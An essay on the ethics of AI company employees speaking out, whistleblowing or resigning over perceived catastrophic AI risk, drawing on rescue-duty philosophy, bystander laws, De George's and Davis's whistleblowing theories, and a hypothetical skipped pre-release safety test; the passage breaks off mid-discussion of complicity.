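# Do AI company employees who see a danger have a duty to speak out or resign?

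## What a duty to rescue is, and what an AI company employee can do

Some people who build advanced AI systems believe the technology could kill very large numbers of people, and some of them think their own employer is making that more likely. Do they have a moral duty to act on that belief by objecting, telling someone outside the company, or leaving? The question drew unusual attention in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models.

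Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned that day. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards AI that improves itself past human ability, and "gambling with our lives". In his account, many staff at OpenAI had never really understood what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic did understand, he said, but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first despite the risk. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

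Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he explained that he had been there for four months, and that employees must stay six before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He still held equity in OpenAI. He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners somewhere.

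Coxon ended his thread by asking researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He assumed that people who see a danger owe something to those it threatens. Moral philosophers have debated this assumption for decades, mostly through one example.

### The child in the pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during a famine in East Bengal, the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He concluded that he ought to wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes, because the child would otherwise die. Hardly anyone disagrees. In *Child in the Pond*, a later retelling, Singer describes asking students whether ruining their shoes or being late for work would change their answer, and they say it wouldn't.

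The example isolates what can be called the bystander duty, the duty to act against a danger that one did not cause but sees and can help with. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) gives the standard formulation, that anyone who can prevent serious harm to another person at minimal sacrifice to herself has a moral duty to do so. She has this duty as a moral agent, whatever her job or her relation to the victim. The usual conditions are a serious danger, knowledge of it, the ability to help, and a modest sacrifice. A case that meets them all is an easy rescue. If helping may require a great sacrifice, the rescue is risky, and many people would then call it supererogatory, which Singer defines as good to do but not wrong not to do.

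The pond example leaves open how much a rescuer must be willing to sacrifice. Singer offered two principles. Under the stronger one, we must prevent bad things whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under the weaker one, we must prevent only very bad things, and only when doing so sacrifices nothing morally significant. Both require a rescuer to accept muddy clothes, but they may differ on whether an employee must give up a career. Losing a job and a block of shares is not comparable to other people losing their lives, so under the stronger principle an employee who could save lives by speaking would have to speak. But a livelihood is surely morally significant, so under the weaker principle the same employee might be free to stay quiet.

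Many bioethicists think the duty to rescue ends where significant risks or burdens begin. Rulli and Millum doubt this. Suppose the owner of an expensive sports car could save a child stuck on a railway line only by pushing the car into the path of the train. Many people think the owner must do so. Rulli and Millum also point to psychiatrists, who have a duty to warn third parties about a dangerous patient even though doctors who breach confidentiality can face civil or criminal liability. This is their closest example to the situation of an AI employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

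The comparison with psychiatrists is imperfect because psychiatrists belong to a profession, and professionals often have heavier duties of rescue than other people. Firefighters, for example, must risk their lives, and doctors must give time and resources. Rulli and Millum trace these heavier duties to the profession's history, an implicit contract with society, and the fact that each member took on the role voluntarily. AI researchers also chose their work, but it is far from obvious that society has an implicit contract with them, so it is hard to say whether they owe more than an ordinary passer-by.

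Philosophers also disagree about how far the duty extends. Singer held that neither the distance between rescuer and victim nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* (2020) defends a much narrower view. It grants that virtually everyone believes in the duty, but derives it from the direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim and limits it to such encounters. An AI researcher has no such encounter, because the people at risk are everyone, or whoever is alive when something goes wrong. If the narrower view is right, the duty that binds the passer-by at the pond may not apply to the researcher, and a case for speaking out would have to rest on some other duty.

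### Helping and not harming

One candidate is the duty not to do harm. If the passer-by had pushed the child in, we would judge him by a stricter standard, and most people think this holds in general. *Killing and letting die* (2001), in the Encyclopedia of Ethics, describes the common-sense view that we may not kill people but have a much more limited duty to aid them.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The best-known challenge comes from James Rachels, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels argues that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and so killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that it takes much stronger reasons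 to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it, even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally bad. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so their cases cannot show this difference in what it takes to justify each act.

Quinn's version is the useful one for employees because they have many possible justifications, such as a family to support, a belief that a worse company would take the lead, or a hope of doing good from inside. Some of these might excuse failing to prevent a danger but not adding to it.

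The excuse that Coxon put to his colleagues, "it's happening anyway", also carries much more weight against a duty to help than against a duty not to do harm, since nobody has to attempt a rescue that cannot succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but that does not make what Franz did any less wrong. Training a language model is very unlike torture, because the harm is a risk and no one intends it, so the example does not show that anyone at an AI company is doing wrong. It does show that having a willing replacement is not always a defence.

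Duties also differ in how much choice they leave, a distinction that goes back to Immanuel Kant. He defined a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in favour of inclination (Kant Lexicon, *Perfect duties*). Keeping a promise is a typical example. Imperfect duties, such as the duty of beneficence, leave more choice, but Kant scholars dispute how much. On the rigorist reading, a person may not pass up a chance to help others just to pursue some interest of her own. Galvin, in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends the more permissive reading, on which she may.

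The drowning child doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Saving the child is an act of help, yet having given to charity last week doesn't excuse anyone from it. If AI employees' duty to help is imperfect, a researcher who keeps quiet but gives away half her salary, or spends her evenings on safety research, may have done enough. If their duty is as strict as the one at the pond, and speaking up would help, she has not done enough.

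### What the law demands of bystanders

Countries disagree about whether the law should require people to rescue others. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. *Am I My Brother's Keeper* (Yamen, Carr and Bartholomew, 2019) quotes the English jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, who wrote in 1883, almost ninety years before Singer's article, about people who stand around a shallow pool and let a child drown in it. Stephen called them "shameful cowards" but thought that "they can hardly be said to have killed the child". American courts took a similar view. In an 1897 New Hampshire case, a mill supervisor told an eight-year-old boy who did not understand English to leave. The boy stayed, and a machine crushed his hand. The court held that the mill's only duty to a trespasser was to refrain from violence.

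Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five exceptions to the American rule: a person may owe help after injuring someone negligently, after injuring someone innocently, because of a special relationship, after starting a rescue, or because a statute requires it. Under the second exception, someone who did nothing wrong can still owe help to a person he has hurt. Vermont has a statute that requires help. Vermont Statutes' *Emergency medical care* says that anyone who knows another person faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance, unless doing so would endanger the helper or interfere with important duties to others, or someone else is already helping. The maximum fine is $100.

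Civil-law countries, whose systems rest on comprehensive codes, are generally more demanding. The French Justice Ministry set out France's rule in its reply to a written question in the National Assembly, *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique* (Brugnera, 2018). A person who deliberately withholds help from someone in peril, when they could have given or summoned it without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Someone who tries to help but uses ineffective means commits no offence.

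German law has a similar provision, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case in which an 83-year-old man fell in a bank lobby and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Four customers walked past him before a fifth called an ambulance, and he died a week later. The court fined three of the four between €2,400 and €3,600, even though a medical report found that earlier help would not have saved him and the three said they had taken him for a homeless man asleep. It excused the fourth on medical grounds.

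Applying any of these laws to an AI researcher who kept quiet would be a stretch, because they deal with a particular person in immediate physical peril. But they do show what legislators have thought reasonable to require of everyone, which in France, Germany and Vermont does not include taking a serious risk. They also show that passing on a warning can count as help. Kaufman's *Bad Samaritan Laws*, a database of more than 200 past, present and proposed statutes, distinguishes a duty to rescue, by stepping in directly, from a duty to report, by notifying the authorities. Most AI employees could not stop a dangerous project themselves, but they can report it.

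### The options open to an employee

Rulli and Millum discuss medical researchers in Mali who discover that a participant in their malaria study has a severe heart defect, untreatable in the country. Flying her abroad for surgery might cost far more than they can be expected to pay. They can still press for a better health system. "We need not choose between doing nothing and sacrificing everything," Rulli and Millum write, and the same goes for someone at an AI company, who has at least six courses open:

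- Object internally, to a manager, a safety team or the board. This usually risks least, but the people who hear the objection may be the ones who chose the policy.
- Report to a regulator or another public authority. The employee may be able to keep the job, and the public may never learn of the report.
- Disclose information to the press, under the employee's own name or anonymously.
- Make a public statement while still employed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives several examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.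 In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development deliberately.
- Leave quietly. This ends the employee's own contribution and tells the outside world nothing.
- Resign publicly, which means leaving and stating the moral reason openly, with or without disclosing non-public information.

An employee can combine several of these, or work through them in order. Coxon chose the last.

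Whistleblowing, in the sense that matters here, means an insider disclosing non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. People often use the word more loosely, as in the Axios headline. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objecting that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he revealed nothing non-public about the practices that concerned him. That seems right, except that Coxon did report that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private, which an outsider could not easily have known. Still, he named no one and described no practice that a regulator could investigate, which drew criticism at the time.

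A whistleblower gives other people something to check, whereas someone who resigns publicly mainly offers a judgement. What they give up by leaving is part of the evidence that the judgement is sincere. A duty to blow the whistle can therefore bind only employees who have something to disclose. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he may have had very little to disclose, but he could still have a duty to resign or to say publicly what he believes.

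### How the employee's position differs from the pond

In the pond case, the rescuer can see the danger. Rulli and Millum describe rescue cases as threats of "near-certain, serious harm", and the Vermont statute applies to a person who *knows* of the harm. By contrast, someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent can still think that humanity will probably be fine. A one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is, by any ordinary standard, worse than one certain drowning, so the uncertainty does not make the danger negligible. But it does mean that two careful colleagues can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether anyone is in danger.

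The passer-by in the example is also usually alone, whereas thousands of people work at frontier AI companies, and much of what alarms them is widely known there. Singer thought it absurd that a person should be less obliged to help because others nearby are doing nothing. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* instead places the responsibility on the whole group until a fair procedure divides it among the members, and AI employees have no such procedure.

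Leaving can also mean giving up a lot of money. Coxon left two months before his shares vested, when, as Nolan reported, Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Colleagues with years of service would have much more to lose in future pay, and perhaps in friendships and professional standing. For many of them the rescue would be risky, or at least not easy. It might also fail, because an employee who speaks out can only hope to persuade executives, legislators or rival companies to act, whereas a passer-by who wades in can expect to come out with the child.

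Finally, the company pays the employee to help build the thing she fears. The passer-by had no part in the child's being in the water, while Coxon had spent three years making models more capable. Resigning and speaking out therefore serve different purposes. Resigning does little to rescue anyone, since the project continues without the person who left, but it makes sense for someone who thinks the work itself is wrong and wants no further part in it. A warning might help protect people, but an employee can give one and still keep working on the next model.

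## The case that employees who see the danger must speak

In 1969 John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann began a seminar at Yale on a question that students were pressing on American universities. If a university owns shares in a company that injures people, must it do anything about it, even though the university itself has injured nobody? Their book from the seminar, *The Ethical Investor* (1972), sets out when someone who did not cause a harm must still act against it. They wrote for shareholders, but their answer fits employees at least as well.

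They called it the Kew Gardens principle, after the part of New York where Winston Moseley murdered 28-year-old Kitty Genovese in March 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 people had witnessed the crime without reporting it. That was false, according to A&E's *How the 1964 Kitty Genovese Murder Spotlighted the Bystander Effect*, but the story spread anyway. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, describe it as a modern parable, the opposite of the good Samaritan. The principle survives the correction, because it depends only on our agreeing that neighbours who behaved as the newspaper described would have done wrong. Four factors decide how strong a person's duty is:

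- Need: how serious the threatened harm is.
- Proximity: how close the person is to it. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann meant mainly closeness in knowledge. Someone who knows about a danger, or whose position means she ought to know, is close to it even from far away.
- Capability: whether the person can do something that would help, without taking on an unreasonable burden.
- Last resort: how unlikely it is that anyone else will help.

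Singer's pond example meets all four conditions, because a child is drowning in front of a passer-by who can wade in, and nobody else is there.

In *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, a review of the book, Peat (1973) questioned the principle and complained that the comparison with Kew Gardens was "no more than a metaphor". Peat argued that buying shares on the stock exchange only swaps pieces of paper between investors, and that the authors should have asked what ties a shareholder to a company's conduct before holding the shareholder responsible for it. This is a fair criticism of the argument about universities, but it has much less force against an argument about employees, whose daily work ties them directly to the company's conduct.

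Mundheim's *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations* summarises the book's conclusion that no shareholder has the right to sit silently while the company injures people, and that each must take whatever action he can to prevent or correct the injury. If that is true of someone who knows the company only from its annual report, it is hard to see why an engineer who has read the internal test results should be free to say nothing. Many AI employees are also shareholders, as Coxon was at OpenAI, so the argument applies to them directly even if the duty depends on owning part of the company.

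### What insiders know

This argument depends mostly on how close employees are to the danger. If closeness means knowledge, they are much closer than almost everyone else. Outsiders see a finished AI model and whatever the company chooses to publish about it. Employees may also know which tests the company ran, how long the safety team had, what the results were, and how managers responded to bad ones. They may know about models the company has not announced.

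In *The Bystander in Commercial Life*, Dubbink (2016) argues that a passer-by becomes a bystander, someone with a duty to respond, when she is "well-placed", meaning that something marks her out from other people. She may be physically close, have expertise, or have an existing relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. A doctor in a cinema is well-placed when a stranger in the audience has a heart attack. An AI safety researcher has both expertise and a relationship with the company creating the risk.

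Legal scholars have proposed similar ideas. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests looking to whistleblowers because AI systems are opaque and trade secrecy and copyright law can hinder disclosure. Bachar (2024), in *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, asks whether anyone with credible knowledge of a coming harm should owe a duty to its future victims. One of Bachar's examples is a former employer who keeps quiet about a serial harasser. The common law mostly imposes no such duty, but the Tarasoff case in California made an exception for a mental health professional who knew that a patient was dangerous. Like the former employer, the therapist had knowledge that other people lacked.

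Some evidence also suggests that if insiders stay silent, few others will speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90 percent of its cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. The sample contains only cases in which somebody blew the whistle, so it doesn't show how often inspectors or journalists would have found the problem without a whistleblower. Still, the cases suggest that suppliers, customers and auditors rarely blow the whistle.

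Professional bodies accept a version of the argument. The Engineering Council, the British regulator, updated its *Guidance on Whistleblowing* in September 2025, according to BINDT. The guidance says engineers have an ethical responsibility to act when they meet a material and unmanaged risk that affects others. Most AI researchers are not registered engineers, but that may not matter. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) argues that engineers in large organisations have the same responsibilities as any other employee in the relevant position. On that view, the duty comes from a person's position and what she can see from it, so it would bind a machine-learning researcher with no professional licence, and perhaps the lawyer who reads the safety reports.

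*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that in 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". If the argument from special knowledge is sound, it supports a duty to warn as well as a right. The people at risk cannot protect themselves against a danger they have no way of learning about, and that gives them a claim on those who know about it.

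### De George's five conditions

An employee who sees a danger can have a duty to act without having a duty to go to the press. The best-known attempt to define when she must go to the press is in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto by the business ethicist Richard De George.

The Ford Pinto was a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could rupture it. In August 1978 a van hit a Pinto on an Indiana highway, the car caught fire, and three teenagers died. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and its engineers knew of inexpensive changes that would have made the tank safer. None of the engineers went public, and De George concluded that they had no duty to.

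His reason was that the engineers' job was to tell management about the danger, and they had no duty to make management accept their view of it. Small cars are more dangerous than large ones. Engineering cannot settle how much safety a buyer should get at a given price, so an engineer can know that a tank may burst without knowing that selling the car is wrong.

De George's conditions reflect this. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. An employee may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

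- Harm: the product will do serious and considerable harm.
- Report: she has made her concerns known to her superiors.
- Channels: having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

For her to have an obligation to go public, De George added two more:

- Evidence: she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the situation and that the company's policy is wrong.
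- Success: she has strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

According to Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle*, the "standard theory" of whistleblowing rests on the bystander duty and applies it to employees. The theory's conditions define what counts as seeing the danger and being able to help when the danger is inside a large company. They also protect the employer, to whom the employee owes some loyalty, from accusations it has had no chance to answer.

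The conditions grew milder as people restated them. In TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course for engineers, the employee has to try only those internal procedures that are sensible given the risks to other people and herself. She needs good reason to believe that speaking will *probably* prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page for computing students, requires only a reasonable chance of success. These small changes in wording change the answer in many realistic cases.

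### A skipped test

Suppose Hanna is an engineer at a frontier AI company that is two weeks from releasing a new model. The company has promised publicly to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, including whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Hanna finds from the records that nobody ran the biology test on this one. Her manager tells her that the previous model passed and the release date can't move. The head of safety and the board both side with the manager. Hanna has copies of the test logs and the emails. A regulator can delay the release until the company runs the test.

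Her duty is about as strong as it could be under the Kew Gardens factors. The possible harm is grave, she knows about the gap, unlike outsiders, she can report it, and everyone at the company who could fix it has refused.

De George's conditions also require Hanna to report, provided we read the harm condition as the computing page does, as a substantial *threat* of serious harm. On the original wording she fails the condition, because she can't show that the model will do serious harm. It may be safe, and she can't tell without the missing test. She might then not even be permitted to go public, and a company could silence its engineers by never checking anything, so the computing page's reading is more sensible. Hanna's documents can't prove that the model is dangerous, but they do prove that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. This puts her in a stronger position than the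 Pinto engineers, because management has broken its own rule and she doesn't need to argue that her judgement about acceptable risk is better than theirs. A disclosure would also very likely work, because it only has to get the test run.

Now change one fact at a time, leaving the rest as they were.

- *The skipped test measured how fast the model answers.* No one is in danger. Hanna has no duty to tell outsiders and, given what she owes her employer, probably no business doing so.
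- *She hasn't told anyone yet.* De George would not permit her to go public, and the last-resort factor is missing too, since her manager might simply run the test. Her duty is to walk down the corridor.
- *The release is tonight and the board next meets in a month.* Under the original wording she must wait for the board, by which time the model is out. Under the milder wording she has already used every channel that the danger leaves time for, and she must report now.
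- *She has no logs, only a remark that a colleague made at lunch.* She may go public once she has tried the internal channels, but De George would not say she must. By the Kew Gardens factors she is not off the hook, because her position gives her access to the records. She ought to go and look.
- *A colleague has already sent the regulator the same logs.* The need for Hanna in particular has mostly gone. De George has no separate condition for this, though one could say that her disclosure no longer prevents anything.
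- *The company has already published the model for anyone to download, and nobody can recall it.* Going public cannot now prevent the release. On De George's view she may speak but need not, unless a warning would help people prepare or stop the company skipping the test next time.
- *Speaking would cost her her home.* The original five conditions don't mention this at all. The milder version does, since it asks whether she can prevent the harm at reasonable cost, and the capability factor also allows for it.

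Something similar happened in the 1980s, when Margaret Goodearl, a supervisor at Hughes Aircraft, found that staff were skipping required tests on microchips meant for military equipment. In an exercise on the computing page, students use De George's five conditions to decide whether she had to blow the whistle. They also list what she owed to other people, including her subordinates and her family, whom the conditions don't mention.

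Hanna has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement. Foster, writing from a Christian standpoint in *Whistleblowing*, distinguishes breaking a contract from breaking the criminal law. If AI really threatens all of humanity, he thinks it "at least arguable" that an employee must blow the whistle even in breach of contract. That seems too cautious for Hanna's case. A promise to keep a company's secrets gives her a reason to stay silent about its plans and methods, but hardly about a safety test it has told the public it always runs.

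### A worry about the whole industry

Coxon had no skipped test to report, only a worry about the race between the companies. Suppose Hanna is in the same position.

If she is right, the need is far greater than before, but almost everything else is weaker. De George wrote about a product, and no single product is the problem here. She can tell her superiors, but they may already agree with her and believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so it is unclear what exhausting the internal channels would mean. She has no document that would convince an impartial observer, because well-informed people with no stake in the matter disagree about it. She also has no strong evidence that one more warning would slow anyone down. De George would allow her to speak but would not require it. Like Coxon, she would not be whistleblowing.

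The Kew Gardens factors support the same conclusion. Journalists, legislators and academics can see the race too, so Hanna's closeness to it is less unusual than her closeness to the missing test was, and she is not anybody's last resort.

Dubbink's paper suggests that Hanna still has a duty, though a looser one. He discusses problems so large that one person's efforts make no noticeable difference, such as child labour or a refugee crisis. He points out that nobody can see such a problem the way one sees a drowning person, only instances that represent it. He argues that the duty of rescue doesn't apply, because the problem lacks the right kind of urgency for the individual who faces it, but that the duty of beneficence does. This duty leaves her room for an ordinary life but doesn't allow her to ignore the problem. If he is right, Hanna must do something about the race over the course of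 her career but has a good deal of choice about what.

The AI race may not belong on Dubbink's list. Only a few thousand people work at the frontier companies, and any of them is far closer to the decisions than a shopper is to a factory that employs children. A case in *The Ethical Investor* fits better. A company pollutes a river legally, and cleaning up alone would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Mundheim reports that *The Ethical Investor* still counts the pollution as an injury and says the shareholders should push the company to lead an industry-wide effort. Applied to AI, this would mean that "we can't stop unless the others do" may excuse a company for continuing, but not for failing to seek an agreement. An employee with Hanna's worry could reasonably have a duty to press for one, inside the company and, if that fails, in public.

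Her duty would also become stricter if she could state her worry as specific facts. Outsiders can form their own opinion that the company is going too fast, but only insiders know that the safety team asked for six weeks to test a model and was given four days, which a regulator could check.

### Do the conditions excuse nearly everyone?

Critics have often objected that hardly anyone could meet De George's evidence and success conditions. Companies control their own records, and an employee who copies them may be breaking a rule or a law. She also cannot have strong evidence in advance that a disclosure will prevent harm, because that depends on what regulators, reporters and executives do next.

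Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Morton Thiokol, warned before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986 that cold weather could cause the rubber seals in its booster rockets to fail. Managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*, he could do nothing effective without violating what he saw as his obligations to his employer. Although Boisjoly had strong reason to speak out, De George probably would not have required him to call a newspaper that night, because the data on cold seals were suggestive but incomplete and a reporter could hardly have stopped the countdown.

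The conditions also reward bad behaviour by companies. If a company keeps poor records or is known for ignoring its critics, everyone who works there has a weaker duty to speak, so that duty could be weakest for the employees who have the most to report.

In De George's defence, he was saying when silence is *wrong*, which is a much harsher judgement than saying that speech would be good. Whistleblowers often suffer badly. Boisjoly was put on permanent leave after he spoke publicly about the disaster. It seems unfair to blame someone for declining to go through that for nothing, just as we don't blame a passer-by for not trying to save a child she has no hope of reaching. This is a good reason to require some chance of success, but it doesn't show that the employee needs strong evidence of it. A passer-by who thinks she has an even chance of reaching the child must surely try.

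A duty to speak is not much use to employees if it depends on multiplying a warning's chance of success by the number of lives at stake. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, as Hubinger estimates, and one employee's warning would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a coming catastrophe, then with eight billion people alive, the warning saves 800 lives on average. By this reasoning, practically every worried employee meets the success condition and must speak. But no one can tell whether the right figure is one in a million or one in a billion, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a weak warning makes people less willing to believe the next one.

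A more workable repair is to require only that the disclosure reach someone who can check the facts and has the power to act on them. An employee can often know whether it will reach such a person, but she can rarely know that it will prevent the harm. Under this standard, what the regulator does afterwards is the regulator's responsibility. The evidence condition can be relaxed in a similar way, so that she needs enough evidence to justify an investigation but not enough to win a trial. If a few hours with the records would settle the matter, she should check them first.

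With these changes, the conditions no longer excuse nearly everyone. The engineer who finds the skipped test has a duty to speak, and Boisjoly would have had one if he could have reached an independent official with the power to stop the launch. Someone with a general fear about the industry still has no duty to go public with it, which seems right.

### Warning and resigning

This argument does not require Hanna to resign. The people in danger need her information, and if she quits without explaining why, the release goes ahead with the test still missing and one fewer employee who is concerned about it. The duty doesn't always require her to go public either. A confidential report to a regulator who can act would fulfill it, and going to the press makes sense only when there is no such regulator or the regulator has done nothing.

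Simon, Powers and Gunnemann took a similar view of selling shares, which is how an investor leaves a company. Peat reports that they ranked a dozen tactics by how aggressive they were, with selling near the bottom and public statements at the top, above even going to court. They believed that universities could influence a company only while they remained shareholders, and should sell only after everything else had failed. An employee who leaves also loses the closeness that gave rise to her duty, because she will no longer be there to notice when the company skips the next test.

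Sometimes an employee can deliver the warning only by resigning. She may be unable to speak freely while she works there, or people may ignore her until she gives up something valuable to show that she means it. In those cases the duty to warn includes a duty to resign, provided she can reasonably bear the loss. An employee who can get a hearing without resigning may stay in her job.

A duty to resign that holds whether or not a warning would be effective needs a different basis. In *Reflections on Ethics*, McGinn (2023) lists among the basic responsibilities of scientists and engineers not causing harm through their work and preventing harm. The duty to warn is part of preventing harm. If Hanna's own job is to prepare the untested model for release, she also has to consider whether she is causing harm, and reporting the missing test doesn't obviously entitle her to carry on with the release.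 She might only need to refuse that task, but if the whole project is dangerous, there may be no harmless task to move to. The philosopher Michael Davis has criticised De George for overlooking that most whistleblowers helped do the work they came to object to.

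## The case that employees are participants, not bystanders

An engineer has spent two years making AI models more capable, and she believes that such models may one day kill people. If she is right, she has been helping to create the danger. That makes her a participant rather than a bystander, so she falls under the stricter duty not to do harm.

Michael Davis built a theory of whistleblowing on this point. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, compared the standard theory, which is essentially De George's conditions, with what people know about real whistleblowers. He found "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule", and sorted them into three paradoxes:

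- Burden: if whistleblowing is a kind of rescue, any minimally decent person should be willing to do it, because it costs little compared with the harm it prevents. In fact whistleblowers often lose their jobs and sometimes their careers. Few people would demand that much of a passer-by.
- Missing harm: De George was thinking of injuries and deaths, but many whistleblowers reveal fraud, waste or lies that injure nobody in that sense.
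- Failure: De George requires strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. Whistleblowers rarely prevent it, because the damage is already done or the organisation carries on regardless.

Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who warned about the seals on *Challenger*. His warning on the night before the launch stayed within his company and its client, NASA. He became a whistleblower only after the seven astronauts had died, when he testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. His testimony may have prevented a false historical record, but Davis thinks calling that a harm stretches the word until it means little more than "moral wrong".

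Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misread it. De George was saying when an employee *must* go public, so someone who suffered terribly for speaking out and achieved nothing is no counterexample, because she did more than her duty. This reply works well against the paradoxes of burden and failure, but less well against the paradox of missing harm. De George makes serious harm a condition for being *permitted* to go public, and it would be strange if Boisjoly had needed an excuse for telling the truth to a commission.

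### Davis's complicity theory

Davis starts again from whistleblowers' own involvement. In a passage that Foster quotes, he suggests that their obligation might "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that comes from contributing to it, even when others are its main authors. On Davis's theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can properly act for the public, when six conditions hold:

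- What she would reveal comes from her work for the organisation.
- She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
- She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
- She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not reveal what she knows.
- She is justified in both beliefs.
- Both beliefs are true.

The list doesn't include the chance of success or what the employee stands to lose. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* explains that people who take this view regard complicity as wrong whatever its consequences. *Obligatory whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) applies the same idea to civil servants who know of government wrongdoing.

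Boisjoly meets the conditions. He believed that Morton Thiokol was trying to mislead the government about why the shuttle exploded. He had worked on the seals and then on the investigation, so if he had gone along with the company's account, his work would have helped to support it. Going along would have made him an accomplice to the cover-up, even though he had argued against the launch.

The theory also changes some of the answers for Hanna, the engineer whose company skipped the biology test on a new model. Her work helps the company release an untested model while the public believes that it tests every one. Under the theory, she must reveal this even if she would lose her home, and even if the model is already out and nobody can recall it, because the company is still deceiving people with her help. This is a severe demand, but we don't usually let people go on harming others just because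 stopping would be expensive.

Suppose a cook in the staff canteen finds the test records. His cooking contributes almost nothing to the release, so on Davis's theory he may have no duty to tell anyone. That can't be right, because he knows about a grave danger and could report it with one phone call. Complicity can explain why Hanna must accept a greater sacrifice than the cook, but it can't replace the bystander duty, which they both have.

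### A duty that comes with the job

Davis still pictures a lone employee opposing an organisation. Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing of that kind can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think it becomes a duty only as part of the ordinary practices by which members of an institution answer to one another and to the public.

As Jing explains their reasoning, Ceva and Bocchiola see an organisation as a system of connected roles that works only if people do what their roles require. When someone abuses a role, the whole organisation functions worse, so reporting the abuse is part of everybody else's job. An internal investigator who reports corruption, for example, is just doing her work. But in their survey *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Ceva and Bocchiola say that a full assessment must consider both this routine duty and the lone dissenter's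 extraordinary act of conscience.

This account fits the people who run safety tests at AI companies. If a manager tells one of them to drop a test that the company's own policy requires, she should report it because that is her job. She doesn't first have to show that anyone would have died.

Ceva and Bocchiola's account is much less useful to someone with Coxon's worry. Jing objects that they assume organisations that are already transparent and mostly work well, where wrongdoing is a one-off event. Coxon's complaint was about the race itself. Racing is the companies' declared strategy, so an employee who reports it to her company hasn't found a malfunction for the company to correct.

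### Responsibility for a small part

Employees of frontier AI companies may share responsibility for the next model even though most of them could individually leave without making a noticeable difference to it.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this conclusion in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that a person is accountable for what a group does when she intentionally does her part in it, whether or not her part changed the outcome. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, no airman would be responsible for the destruction they caused together.

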